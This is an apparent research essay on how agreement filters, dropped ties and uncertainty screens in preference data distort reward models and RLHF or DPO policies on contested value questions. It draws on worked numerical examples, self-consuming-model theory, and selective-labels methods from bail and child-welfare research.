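Forcing raters to choose doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that raters who see no difference pick a response at random. In the Rao–Kupper example, half of the 30% who would have called a tie then choose A, which gives it 65% of the votes. The odds fall to about 1.86, so the reward gap is too small, whereas dropping the ties made it too large. If some of these raters have a slight preference and follow it, forced choices would distort the gap less.

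Ties can be common enough that discarding them matters. *Scalable Bayesian Inference for Bradley–Terry Models with Ties* (Seymour and Hernandez, 2024) reports two surveys in which people with local knowledge compared the risk of honour-based abuse in different parts of two English counties. Participants called a tie in 13.9% of comparisons in one survey and 26.0% in the other. The researchers allowed ties because people in earlier studies had found it tiring to choose between similar areas, and they kept the ties in their analysis by using the Rao–Kupper model.

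Experiments by Chen and colleagues give a practical reason to drop ties when training with ordinary DPO. They compared training on clear preferences alone with training on clear preferences plus near-ties, for translation and summarisation, and the best systems all used only clear preferences. But the near-ties were pairs that an automatic measure or a model had scored similarly, not pairs that people had called equal, and ordinary DPO required a winner for each. The experiments show that treating near-ties as wins can lower the quality of translations and summaries. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the clear preferences preserved the proportions in which people disagree.

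## How does the bias reach the model's behaviour?

Users never see a reward gap. They see what the policy writes, and policy training can enlarge or shrink an error in the reward on the way. When training maximises the reward minus β times the policy's average drift from the reference model, the best possible policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two responses A and B, Z(x) cancels, so the odds of A over B are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(d/β), where d is A's reward minus B's.

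The formula also applies to DPO, because *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its reward by rearranging the same equation, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains.

### Three raters who must agree

Requiring three raters to agree tripled the reward gap in the care-home example. More generally, if n independent raters judge each pair and each prefers A with probability p, the share for A among the pairs that survive a unanimity filter is

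pⁿ / [pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ],

and the odds for A are [p/(1 − p)]ⁿ, so the gap that fits the kept labels is n times the original gap d. This holds for every pair at once. If the reward r fits the full data, n × r fits the kept data equally well, and the fit gives the developer no warning.

In the policy formula, exp(nd/β) equals exp(d/(β/n)), so requiring n raters to agree has the same effect as training on all the judgements and dividing the penalty β by n.

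The equivalence holds only if the raters are independent draws from one population, every pair has the same number of raters, the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices, and both training stages reach their optimum. In that case, a developer could undo the filter by multiplying β by n. But training sets usually combine sources with different numbers of raters and different rules. If the filter triples the gaps on some topics and leaves others unchanged, no single value of β corrects both.

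This example puts the care-home question to a population with two sharply opposed groups. Four fifths of raters prefer A with probability 0.9, and the remaining fifth prefer it with probability 0.1. The pooled share for A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. With three raters per pair, 42% of pairs pass the filter. The table gives the share for A in the labels and in the policy's output, assuming the reference model is equally likely to give either response.

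| Training data | Labels for A | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 96% | 96% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.5, filtering cuts the minority's preferred answer from about one response in nine to one in 530.

The minority group's share of the ratings falls from 20% to about 5.5%. The ratings that remain also misrepresent the group. A vote for B survives only if two other raters also choose B, which happens 7% of the time, while a vote for A survives 55% of the time. As a result, 47% of the minority's surviving ratings favour A, although only 10% of its original ones did. A developer who had recorded each rater's group and looked only at the kept data would conclude that the minority was almost evenly divided.

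Much of this damage comes from mixing the groups on each panel. If all three raters of a pair came from the same group, and the number of panels from each group matched its share of the population, 73% of pairs would pass the filter. The minority would still supply 20% of the remaining ratings, and 80% of all remaining ratings would favour A. How raters are assigned to pairs can matter as much as the filter's threshold, but developers rarely report it.

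### How much the penalty already does

The policy matches the labels only in the β = 1 column, and only because the reference model is neutral. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard RLHF distorts the shares even with a perfect reward model. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy does not reflect the minority's preference at all.

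The experiments used β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. At 0.1, the weakest penalty, the unfiltered policy in the two-group example would give response B only about once in 35,000 responses, so filtering could hardly make B rarer. At this β, filtering matters most for questions on which people are almost evenly split. If 51% prefer A, the policy gives A 60% of the time without a filter and 77% of the time with a three-rater unanimity filter.

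The policy's behaviour also depends on the reference model. If the reference model is four times as likely to give B as A, then at β = 1 the policy trained on all the judgements gives A 42% of the time, and the policy trained on unanimous pairs gives it 85% of the time. The filter triples the reward gap but doesn't change the reference model's odds, so it weakens any protection the reference model gave the minority's answer.

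A reference model rarely gives two individual texts equal odds. When Xiao and colleagues generated two responses to a prompt with Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all the probability, perhaps because longer texts have much lower probabilities. So A and B in these calculations are best read as kinds of response, such as all those that argue for honouring the parent's wish.

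Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the policy's own probabilities, whose optimum reproduces the reward model's shares. In their main test on Llama-2-7B, the penalty reduced the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure. But it corrects only what happens after reward modelling, so with a reward model trained on the unanimous pairs, the optimum would be 96%.

### When the kept pairs say little about a value

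Even a filter that leaves the surviving labels faithful can change the policy, by removing the evidence about one part of the reward.

Suppose a response's reward is w_q × q + w_c × c, where q is quality that everyone recognises, and c is 1 if the response honours the parent's wish and 0 if it argues for the move. This additive reward is the oldest way to predict Bradley–Terry scores from features, and Sun and colleagues trace it to 1973. Let w_q be 2 and w_c be 0.85, so that 70% of people prefer a response that honours the wish to an equally good one that argues for the move.

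A filter now keeps only pairs whose quality differs by 2 points, which adds 4 to the reward gap. If the better response honours the wish, the gap is 4.85 and 99.2% of people prefer it. If the better response argues for the move, the gap is 3.15 and 95.9% prefer it. The difference between 99.2% and 95.9% is the only information the kept pairs give about the contested value. If both kinds of pair are equally common, it takes about 16 kept pairs to measure w_c as precisely as one pair whose responses are equal in quality.

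With so little evidence, the fitted weight depends heavily on regularisation, a penalty that keeps weights near a starting value. In a simple regression, the starting value is usually zero. A reward model built from a language model starts from what that model learned earlier, and short training keeps it close to that starting point. The table shows the predicted share for A on the care-home pair after 1,000 labels, with labels in exactly the expected proportions and a penalty of 6.5 times the squared distance of w_c from its starting value.

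| Starting value of w_c | Prediction before training | After 1,000 pairs of equal quality | After 1,000 pairs with a large quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 68% | 52% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 62% |
| 3 | 95% | 73% | 92% |

The true share is 70% in every case. With pairs of equal quality, all three models predict a share close to this. After filtering, their predictions range from an even split to near-unanimity, although the people and their opinions are the same.

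The bias gets worse if both responses in each kept pair take the same side on the contested value. No kept pair then compares the two sides, so positivity fails for that value and the reward model's prediction about it stays where it started.

Quality can also become tied to one side when developers pair a stronger model's response with a weaker one's, as for *Olmo 3*. Suppose the stronger model always argues for the move and the weaker one for the parent's wish. The labels then determine only that 2w_q − w_c = 3.15. A slight penalty on both weights selects the smallest values that fit, w_q = 1.26 and w_c = −0.63, so the weight on the stance includes part of people's preference for quality. With these weights, the reward model predicts that 35% of people prefer A. If the stronger model had always argued for honouring the wish, the prediction would have been about 72%.

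The majority favours A, but the filtered reward model may favour A strongly, barely or not at all, depending on the base model and on which model wrote the better answers. None of these outcomes is a drift towards consensus. The policy depends on the base model in a further way, because it keeps the reference model's odds where the fitted w_c is close to zero.

The result may still look like consensus. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models often assigned more than 99% probability to a dominant opinion. A policy that falls back on such a model will give confident answers about the care home, regardless of what the public thinks.

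Real reward models are neural networks with no separate weight for each value, so a developer cannot check w_c directly. Using DPO, which has no explicit reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how DPO policies generalise beyond the training distribution compared with policies trained using an explicit reward model, and filtering out contested prompts puts them outside that distribution.

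### A reward model that filters its own data

Many developers repeatedly collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. If the reward model also filters the next batch of preferences, its errors can compound, as *Two Minds Better Than One* warned.

A simple example shows how quickly repeated filtering can exaggerate a majority preference. Suppose the filter keeps each label with the probability that the current reward model gives it, which is a softer version of checking whether the label matches the model's preference. The first model learns the true share of labels for A, 70%. Its filter then keeps 70% of the labels for A and 30% of those for B, so the next model learns a share of 84%. If each round starts with fresh labels, the reward gap between A and B grows by the same amount each time, and the following two models learn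 93% and 97%. If the developer instead filters the surviving labels again, the gap doubles each round, and those two models learn 97% and 99.9%.

An entropy filter avoids this feedback because it treats votes for A and B alike. If an earlier error has made the model too sure of A, the pair passes the filter with its labels still split 70 to 30, and training pulls the prediction back toward that split. So when a reward model filters its own data, it is safer to test how close the scores are than whether the label is right.

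The policy also narrows the data. When a policy gives A 74% of the time, 38% of the response pairs drawn from it contain one A and one B. That share falls to 8% when the policy gives A 96% of the time, and to 0.4% at 99.8%. Later raters then have almost no chance to say that they prefer B, even if the developer has stopped filtering.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a related feedback loop. They split the gradient that an ideal, far-sighted policy would follow into the usual policy gradient and a term for how the policy's responses change the next reward model. Standard training omits the second term. The policy then produces responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the error. In their small-network experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was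 too simple to represent what people wanted. Their theory assumes that the reward model has a single best fit. Their analysis supports the general worry about feedback, but their loop contains no filter, so it doesn't show how much a filter adds.

### What makes repeated selection narrow the output

The theory closest to repeated filtering comes from work on models that train on selected samples of their own output. In Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, the model generates K candidates, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains only on the picks. When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the model is

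p_t(x) ∝ p_0(x) exp(t × r(x)),

which is the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t. The arithmetic is that of the unanimity filter, with rounds in place of raters. Three rounds of unfiltered selection on the pooled reward in the two-group example give A 96% of the time, exactly as one round with three-rater unanimity does at β = 1.

In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, even if the others' reward is only slightly lower. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions, so the process does not always end in a single answer.

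One of their experiments selected images by a classifier's confidence, which is close to an uncertainty filter. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and rewarded images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes grew steadily more uneven over the rounds, presumably because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A confidence filter can therefore favour certain content even if nobody designed it to. When original photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose.

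The collapse depends on using one fixed reward for every selection, building each round on the previous model, and adding no outside data.

#### Outside data and a fixed reference

The effect does not accumulate if developers measure the penalty against the original model in every round and leave the reward unchanged, because every round then has the same optimum. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical methods may instead use the previous round's policy as the reference, which makes the exponent grow with each round.

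Original data has a similar effect. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference distribution if the ratio of selected to original data is below 1/(K − 1). With four candidates (K = 4), this means selected data makes up less than a quarter of the total. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model from people who selected images maliciously.

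People's tastes may also shift towards what they are shown. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this shift to the loop. Without outside data, an output that starts with a large enough advantage takes over, so the result depends on the starting point. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while those who initially preferred cats drove the model towards cats. When original photographs made up 90% of every batch, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

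A theorem also guarantees that enough reference data leads to the same outcome from any starting point, but its condition is very conservative. At the choice sharpness used in the experiment, the guarantee holds only if selected data makes up less than about one part in ten billion of the total. The experiment used 10%, so it is better evidence than the theorem.

The contents of the outside data matter as much as the amount. When an even mix of photographs supplied half of each batch, the four classes that Wei and colleagues wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% of the output. A reference set weighted towards those classes kept all four above 8% while supplying only a third of the batch. With preference data, if the outside data has itself passed an agreement filter, it will hold the model at the shares left by that filter.

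#### Several judges

Having several judges can narrow a model's output or preserve its variety, depending on how the pipeline combines their choices. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyses a process in which a model's owner and the public take turns selecting outputs. If they share any favourites, only those survive. If they share none, the owner's favourites survive and the public only chooses among them. This is the clearest theoretical case of a drift to easy consensus. It arises because both judges must select an output, just as every rater must agree on a pair under a unanimity rule.

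Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, change only how the pipeline divides selections between two reward functions. For each selection, it draws one of the two at random, with probabilities q and 1 − q, and uses only that one to choose. If the outputs that score highest on each reward function score badly on the other, the model converges to a mixture of the two groups, with shares close to q and 1 − q. If the two groups are too similar, the model can still collapse onto a compromise between them.

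The 2025 paper concluded that no repeated Bradley–Terry selection could keep both sides' favourite outputs, treat the two sides equally and reach a result that doesn't depend on its starting point. Random alternation appears to do all three when each side has a single favourite output and q is 0.5, so the impossibility seems specific to the sides selecting in turn.

The 2026 paper also tested a small language model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, over 30 rounds. Selecting only for helpfulness made its responses less safe, and selecting only for safety made them less helpful. Alternating equally between the two kept both scores competitive and preserved more varied wording (about 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49%). However, the same person may want both helpfulness and safety, so this is weaker evidence about groups with opposed values.

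Unequal weights preserved much less variety than equal weights in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with one reward for each of two classes. Class entropy was 1.10 with equal weights, but 0.04 when the less common reward made 30% of the selections, about the same as with a single reward. The theory predicts that the less common reward's favourites keep a 30% share if they are well separated from the other reward's, so either the two rewards overlapped too much or training departed too far from the perfect retraining that the theory assumes. The minority in the two-group example is even smaller, at 20%.

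## What if the uncertain cases were never labelled?

The calculations so far assume that people voted on every case before the filter removed it. In many pipelines nobody votes on the removed cases, so the developer has no record of what was lost.

### Three ways to lose a judgement

Developers sometimes discard people's judgements of a pair after collecting them, as NVIDIA did with the high-disagreement samples in HelpSteer2. Those judgements still existed, so Zhang and colleagues could restore them and study what the raters had disagreed about. A developer who stores such judgements can also train a second model on all the data and compare it with the one trained on the filtered data.

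In other pipelines, such as AERO, software screens out a pair before anyone judges it. The prompt and both responses may still be stored, but nobody knows how people would have judged them.

Raters can also decline to choose, either by skipping a prompt or by saying that neither response is acceptable. HelpSteer3 removes a pair if even one rater says the latter. A refusal carries some information, but it doesn't show which way the rater leaned, and the reason for refusing may be related to the rater's view. In the care-home case, suppose that half of the people who favour the move (response B) skip the question because they have been through it themselves, while only a tenth of the others skip. Of every 100 people asked, 63 then vote for A and 15 for B, so A appears to have 81% support instead of 70%.

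A developer can use stored data to restore only the judgements that someone made and then discarded. If a screen or a refusal prevented a judgement, the developer has to collect it later or infer it from other evidence. Most research on inferring missing judgements concerns courts, lenders and hospitals.

### Judges and defendants

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases receive one. The standard example comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues. A judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail, and the court can find out whether the defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge agrees to the release.

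Let X be the recorded facts of a case, Y the outcome, and D = 1 a decision to release the defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on released defendants estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), although the court wants P(Y | X). These can differ greatly if judges notice things the records omit.

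Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Fifty have relatives with them in court, and 10% of these would miss their hearing. Half of the other fifty would miss theirs, so the true rate is 30%. A judge who notices the relatives releases everyone in the first group and ten people from the second. About 10 of the 60 released defendants miss their hearing, and a model trained on them predicts 17% for everybody with that record. A test on other released defendants would seem to confirm the 17%. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data from the decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

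In preference data, the screen decides which pairs go to raters, much as a judge decides which defendants to release. The raters' verdict is the outcome, and it is observed only for the pairs they receive. Testing a reward model only on pairs that passed the screen therefore doesn't measure how it performs on the rest, just as testing the bail model on released defendants doesn't measure how it performs on those who were jailed.

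Hidden factors are less of a problem in data filtering than in court. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) criticises earlier methods for assuming that the recorded facts explain the selection. This assumption is doubtful for judges, but a scoring model's only input is text, which the developer can store. Hidden factors become a problem again when people do the screening, or when the developer has not saved the version of the model that computed the scores. Saving each version matters for AERO, for example, because its reward models change from round to round.

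A screen can also be stricter with some subjects than with others. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, study a similar case where a biased decision-maker controls who receives a label. In their baseline model, stronger bias against a group leads the trained algorithm to favour that group more, which they call bias reversal. This can happen because a judge who is harsh towards a group releases only its safest members, so the group looks safe in the data. A screen that is especially strict with moral questions could have a similar effect, because it would pass only the pairs in which one answer is plainly better. A reward model trained on those pairs could then predict broad agreement about morals.

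### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose that a court assigns cases to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 20 fail to return. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 14 fail to return. The method estimates how an algorithm would do at the stricter judge's release rate:

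1. Take the 90 defendants whom the lenient judge released, since the court knows all their outcomes.
2. Rank them by the risk that the algorithm predicts.
3. Remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, as if the algorithm had detained them.
4. Count the failures among the 70 who remain.

If 10 of the 70 failed to return, the algorithm would have done better than the stricter judge, who had 14 failures at the same release rate. Random assignment matters because it makes the two caseloads comparable.

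The method also assumes that the algorithm would have detained the ten people whom the lenient judge detained. If it would have released some of them, the count is wrong by an unknown amount. Contraction needs a yes-or-no outcome, is unreliable if the most lenient judge handled few cases, and can't estimate anything at release rates above 90%.

With preference data, the yes-or-no outcome could be whether two raters disagree about a pair. A developer who has sent 90% of candidate pairs to raters can work out which of those pairs a stricter screen would have removed, and how many of the removed pairs raters disagreed about. But contraction gives no information about the 10% that the looser screen withheld. If the screen rejects pairs for being uncertain, those are the pairs raters are most likely to disagree about.

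### Cases that every decision-maker excludes

The usual correction for selection gives more weight to labelled cases that were unlikely to receive a label. If cases of some kind had a one-in-five chance of being labelled, each labelled one counts five times. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova show why this often fails with selective labels, even when the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release them, there are no labelled cases to weight, and a model has to extrapolate from other defendants. A fixed score threshold also leaves some cases with no chance of being labelled, which is called a failure of positivity.

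Their remedy uses the experts' agreement. Every case has a decision even if it has no outcome, so they train a model to predict the decisions. Where the model gives a label less than a 5% chance, they add the case to the training data with the outcome the experts apparently expected. Weighting can then correct the remaining imbalance, provided no hidden factor affects both the decision and the outcome.

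They tested this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The dataset held 83,311 reports about 47,305 children, and the tests used only the first report about each child. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the recorded outcome is whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Filling in the missing outcomes did not change overall performance on the real data, probably because few of the rejected reports were of a kind that workers almost always rejected.

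In a second test, the researchers altered the data so that call workers confidently, and always correctly, rejected a large class of reports. A model trained only on investigated reports did not generalise to the rejected ones. Filling in the workers' verdicts fixed this, which is unsurprising because the verdicts were correct by construction. The more useful finding is that the first model's failure showed up only when the test set included the filled-in cases.

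The method assumes that consistent experts are correct. A later paper, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021), acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias. Observed data alone can't rule this out unless the experts were trying to predict exactly the recorded outcome.

AERO already does something similar when its reward models agree and supply the label themselves. The models share most of their network and learn from the same labels, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among experienced call workers. If they have all learned to favour honouring the parent's wish, every label they fill in will favour it, even though 30% of people disagree.

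When the screen rejects a pair as uncertain, that decision can't substitute for the missing label. A call worker who rejects a report implies that the child is probably safe, but rejecting a pair doesn't imply that people prefer either response. At most, the developer could label the pair as an even split, which would be about right for two nearly identical running plans but wrong for the care-home pair.

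The 2021 paper adds a technique that could help with datasets that have one rater per pair. It trains a model to predict experts' decisions, then uses influence functions, which estimate how much a prediction depends on particular training examples, to identify the experts whose past decisions produced the prediction. A confident prediction suggests consistency only if it depends on many experts rather than one. Applied to a reward model, the technique could show whether the model's confidence about a subject comes from many raters or from one prolific rater. It would still provide no information about pairs unlike any that raters saw.

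### Comparing several screens

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe contraction as a heuristic and put the idea behind it on a firmer basis. They treat the identity of the decision-maker, Z, as an instrumental variable. This is something that affects whether a case gets a label but is otherwise unrelated to what the label would be. It has to meet three conditions:

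- **Relevance:** Decision-makers differ in which cases they let through, even among cases with the same recorded features.
- **Independence:** The assignment of cases to decision-makers is unrelated to hidden factors and to the true outcome, once the recorded features are fixed.
- **Exclusion:** The decision-maker affects the observed label only by deciding whether there is one.

These conditions don't determine the true share of each outcome, but they do limit it. Let Y = 1 mean that a rater prefers the response honouring the parent's wish. If nothing is known about the unjudged pairs, the lowest possible share comes from counting them all as votes for the move, and the highest from counting them all as votes for the wish. Independence means that the same true share applies to every screen, so it must lie within every screen's range:

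max over z of P(D = 1, Y = 1 | Z = z) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ min over z of [P(D = 1, Y = 1 | Z = z) + P(D = 0 | Z = z)].

Suppose a developer has many pairs like the care-home one, divides them at random among three screens, and asks one rater about each pair that passes. Suppose also that 70% of all raters would favour the parent's wish. The table gives invented results per 100 pairs.

| Screen | Votes for the wish | Votes for the move | Never judged | Possible share for the wish |
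|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, strict threshold | 36 | 4 | 60 | 36% to 96% |
| Model 1, loose threshold | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60% to 80% |
| Model 2 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 45% to 75% |

Together, the three screens put the share between 60% and 75%. The strict threshold adds nothing, because the loose one passes every pair that the strict one does. Model 2 passes fewer pairs than the loose threshold but still narrows the range, because it passes different ones. So screens that differ in which pairs they treat as uncertain narrow the range more than screens that differ only in leniency.

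Outside knowledge can narrow the range further. If the developer assumes that people never split more unevenly than 90 to 10 on pairs of this kind, Chen, Li and Mao's bounds narrow to 62–72%.

An exact answer needs a stronger condition. Chen, Li and Mao prove that

P(Y = 1 | X) = Cov(DY, Z | X) / Cov(D, Z | X)

holds only if, among cases with the same recorded features, the hidden factors that make screens treat cases differently are uncorrelated with the outcome. With two screens, the formula divides the difference in votes for the wish by the difference in pairs judged. For the two thresholds in the table, that is (60 − 36)/(80 − 40), or 60%, which is ten points too low. The formula treats the extra pairs that the loose threshold admits as typical of all the pairs. They are in fact closer calls than those that pass the strict threshold, which is why the strict threshold rejected them. The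 developer could include the closeness score among the recorded features, but then pairs below both thresholds would have no labels at all.

Chen, Li and Mao tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment outcomes. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the labels of the applications the officers rejected. The more the hidden factor influenced the officers, the more the new methods improved on training with the visible labels alone. The method based on ranges did better than the exact formula even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because a ratio of two estimated covariances is unstable. Since the researchers assigned the officers at random, the experiment doesn't show how often real assignments meet the conditions.

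Their algorithm also aims only to predict the most likely outcome. A range of 60% to 75% is enough for that, because it lies entirely above half. A developer who wants the reward model to reproduce the population share would still not know where in that 15-point range the share lies.

### Allowing any pattern of selection

In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) ask what we can learn about an existing algorithm without assuming anything about how cases came to be labelled. Their main result covers yes-or-no outcomes and two groups of people. They compare algorithms by the error rate in each group and by the gap between the groups in how often the algorithm outputs yes. They ask whether the current algorithm could be efficient, meaning no alternative improves one of these measures without worsening another.

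The missing labels could take any values, but Liu, Molinari and Velez prove that only one set of values needs checking. They fill in every missing label with the current algorithm's own answer, which makes the algorithm as hard to beat as possible. If an alternative still beats it, then a single replacement lowers the error rate in both groups, without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing labels are.

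A developer could test a filtered reward model without new labels by assuming that people agree with it about every unjudged pair, then looking for a rival model that still predicts both groups of raters better. Because this assumption favors the current model as much as possible, finding such a rival would be strong evidence against the current model, but failing to find one would leave the question open.

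The theorem's conditions limit this use. Every kind of case must include some observed labels of both types, so the theorem doesn't cover any kind that a filter removes completely. The mix of the two groups in every kind of case must also differ from the overall mix. This second condition is plausible when users judge answers to their own prompts, because different people ask different things. It fails when a developer assigns raters to pairs at random, which is otherwise the better design.

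### Could vendors, models or thresholds serve as judges?

Rating vendors are probably the worst instruments, even though they look most like a panel of judges. Developers tend to assign work to them by language or specialism, as with HelpSteer3's multilingual data, so independence fails. Vendors also supply the raters, who may hedge more at one vendor than at another, so exclusion fails too. A developer could avoid the second problem by having vendors screen the pairs and then sending all those that passed to one common pool of raters.

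Using different scoring models is more promising, since they may reject different pairs and they don't cast the votes. The developer would have to fix the pairs first, then randomly assign a scoring model to each. A pipeline like LLM-jp-4's wouldn't work as it stands, because its judge also selects which two of the four responses form the pair, so changing the judge would change which responses raters compare.

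Thresholds often change between batches of data, but so does the policy that writes the responses, which changes the share of close calls, as happened with Llama 2. Comparing an early loose threshold with a later strict one would mix the effect of the threshold with that of the better responses. Assigning thresholds at random within a batch would solve this. But a developer who can do that can also send raters a few randomly chosen pairs without applying any threshold, which gives a direct answer rather than the range that several thresholds would give.

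Raters who skip questions are harder to handle. Treating those who seldom skip as the lenient judges could mislead, because their votes reflect their own views, and people who are comfortable judging a question about dementia care may not think like those who avoid it. A better instrument would change how often raters skip without changing who they are or what they think. For example, the developer could offer a randomly chosen half of the raters a small bonus for answering every question.

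### A preference is not a court record

A defendant either returned to court or didn't, but the vote on a contested pair depends on who casts it. The methods can still apply if the outcome is the vote of a randomly chosen rater, as in the table above, because P(Y = 1 | X) is then the share of people who prefer a response. But an error then means something different from an error in bail cases, where minimising errors makes an algorithm better at predicting who will return. An algorithm that minimises errors on votes predicts the majority's choice on every pair, and the minority's votes count as unavoidable errors.

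The assumption about expert consistency also loses its meaning. Agreement among judges can be evidence that a defendant is dangerous, because that is a question of fact. If every rater at one vendor favours the parent's wish, their agreement is evidence about those raters and perhaps about people like them.

Even in the original settings, the recorded fact may be narrower than what the decision-maker cares about. The hotline's call workers want to know whether a child is at risk, and De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues note that many children at risk are never removed from their homes. The difference between the two kinds of data is therefore partly one of degree.

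If a developer kept the text of a pair that a screen rejected last year, raters can still label it today. But researchers who study courts have to infer what would have happened if a judge had released a detained defendant, because nobody can go back and change the decision.

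## What have experiments found about filtering and values?

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without an uncertainty filter, then compare how the two versions answer questions that divide people. No such experiment appears to have been published as of December 2026. In the closest one, researchers trained models on ratings filtered in different ways, but they mainly measured how toxic the models' writing was. In another study, researchers measured how dropping some raters changes judgements of harm, but they did not train a model.

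### Five ways to handle disagreement

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 individual responses to prompts about gender. An "uncensored" model, which has no safety filtering, wrote the responses, sometimes after being told to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. An average of 3.1 people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Raters gave differing scores to about 85% of the responses on each quality.

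The team then built five training sets from the toxicity ratings, each using a different rule to handle disagreement, and used DPO to train seven models on each set. The models were all uncensored versions with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of their responses from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change from the models' scores before DPO.

| Rule | Ratings or labels in the set | Change in toxicity |
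|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings and round | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only full consensus | About 240 to 270 | −0.039 |

Requiring full consensus, the strictest agreement filter, achieved only a sixth of the reduction that keeping every rating did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that consensus filtering suppresses minority perspectives and weakens alignment.

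### Was the consensus set simply too small?

The number of labels in the consensus set is an estimate, because Ali and colleagues say in their supplement only that full consensus leaves "fewer examples". Raters differed on 84.5% to 86.2% of responses across the five qualities, which leaves between 243 and 273 responses with full agreement for each quality. The number of preference pairs may have been different, because DPO needs two responses to compare. The team did not train on a random subset of the same size, so the experiment can't separate the effect of dropping disagreement from the effect of having much less data.

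The one-rater set allows a rough estimate of the effect of size, because it is close to a random sample of all the ratings. Going from one rating per response to an average of 3.1 increased the reduction in toxicity from 0.146 to 0.242. If the reduction rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of labels, it should be almost zero for a set of 260 labels. If it follows a power law, it should be about 0.06. The actual reduction, 0.039, lies between these predictions, so the size of the consensus set could explain its entire shortfall.

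This estimate is a crude extrapolation from two points, and it may understate the effect of size. The full set adds more ratings of the same responses, while the consensus filter removes whole responses, which probably has a larger effect. Lin and colleagues also found that performance usually fell when a filter kept less than about half of the pairs, and full consensus kept around 15% of the responses.

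After training on the small consensus set, the largest model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, fell from 56.9% to 51.4% on a 1,000-question test of general knowledge. This was its largest fall under any of the five rules. Changes in the other six models ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 1.3, so there was no general pattern of damage.

The sets in the three middle rows of the table each have one label per response, so size can't explain the differences among them. Averaging did much better than majority voting, probably because a vote on a five-point scale often has no winner. Suppose three people rate a response 1, 3 and 4. The average is 2.67, which rounds to 3 and reflects all three ratings. Majority voting broke ties at random, so the label would be one person's rating and the other two would be discarded. When only two people rated a response and disagreed, the label was always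 picked at random. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than using one rater.

Tie-breaking can also favour one answer systematically. In the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, participants accepted response B 220 times, A 212 times and C 193 times. But when the researchers picked one winner per prompt, A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. Giving ties to the response listed first would tend to produce this pattern.

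Averaging also removes disagreement from the label, because ratings of 3, 3 and 3 give the same average as 1, 3 and 5. Yet it did about as well as keeping every rating separate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using every rater's judgement, but weaker evidence that training a model on the disagreement itself helps.

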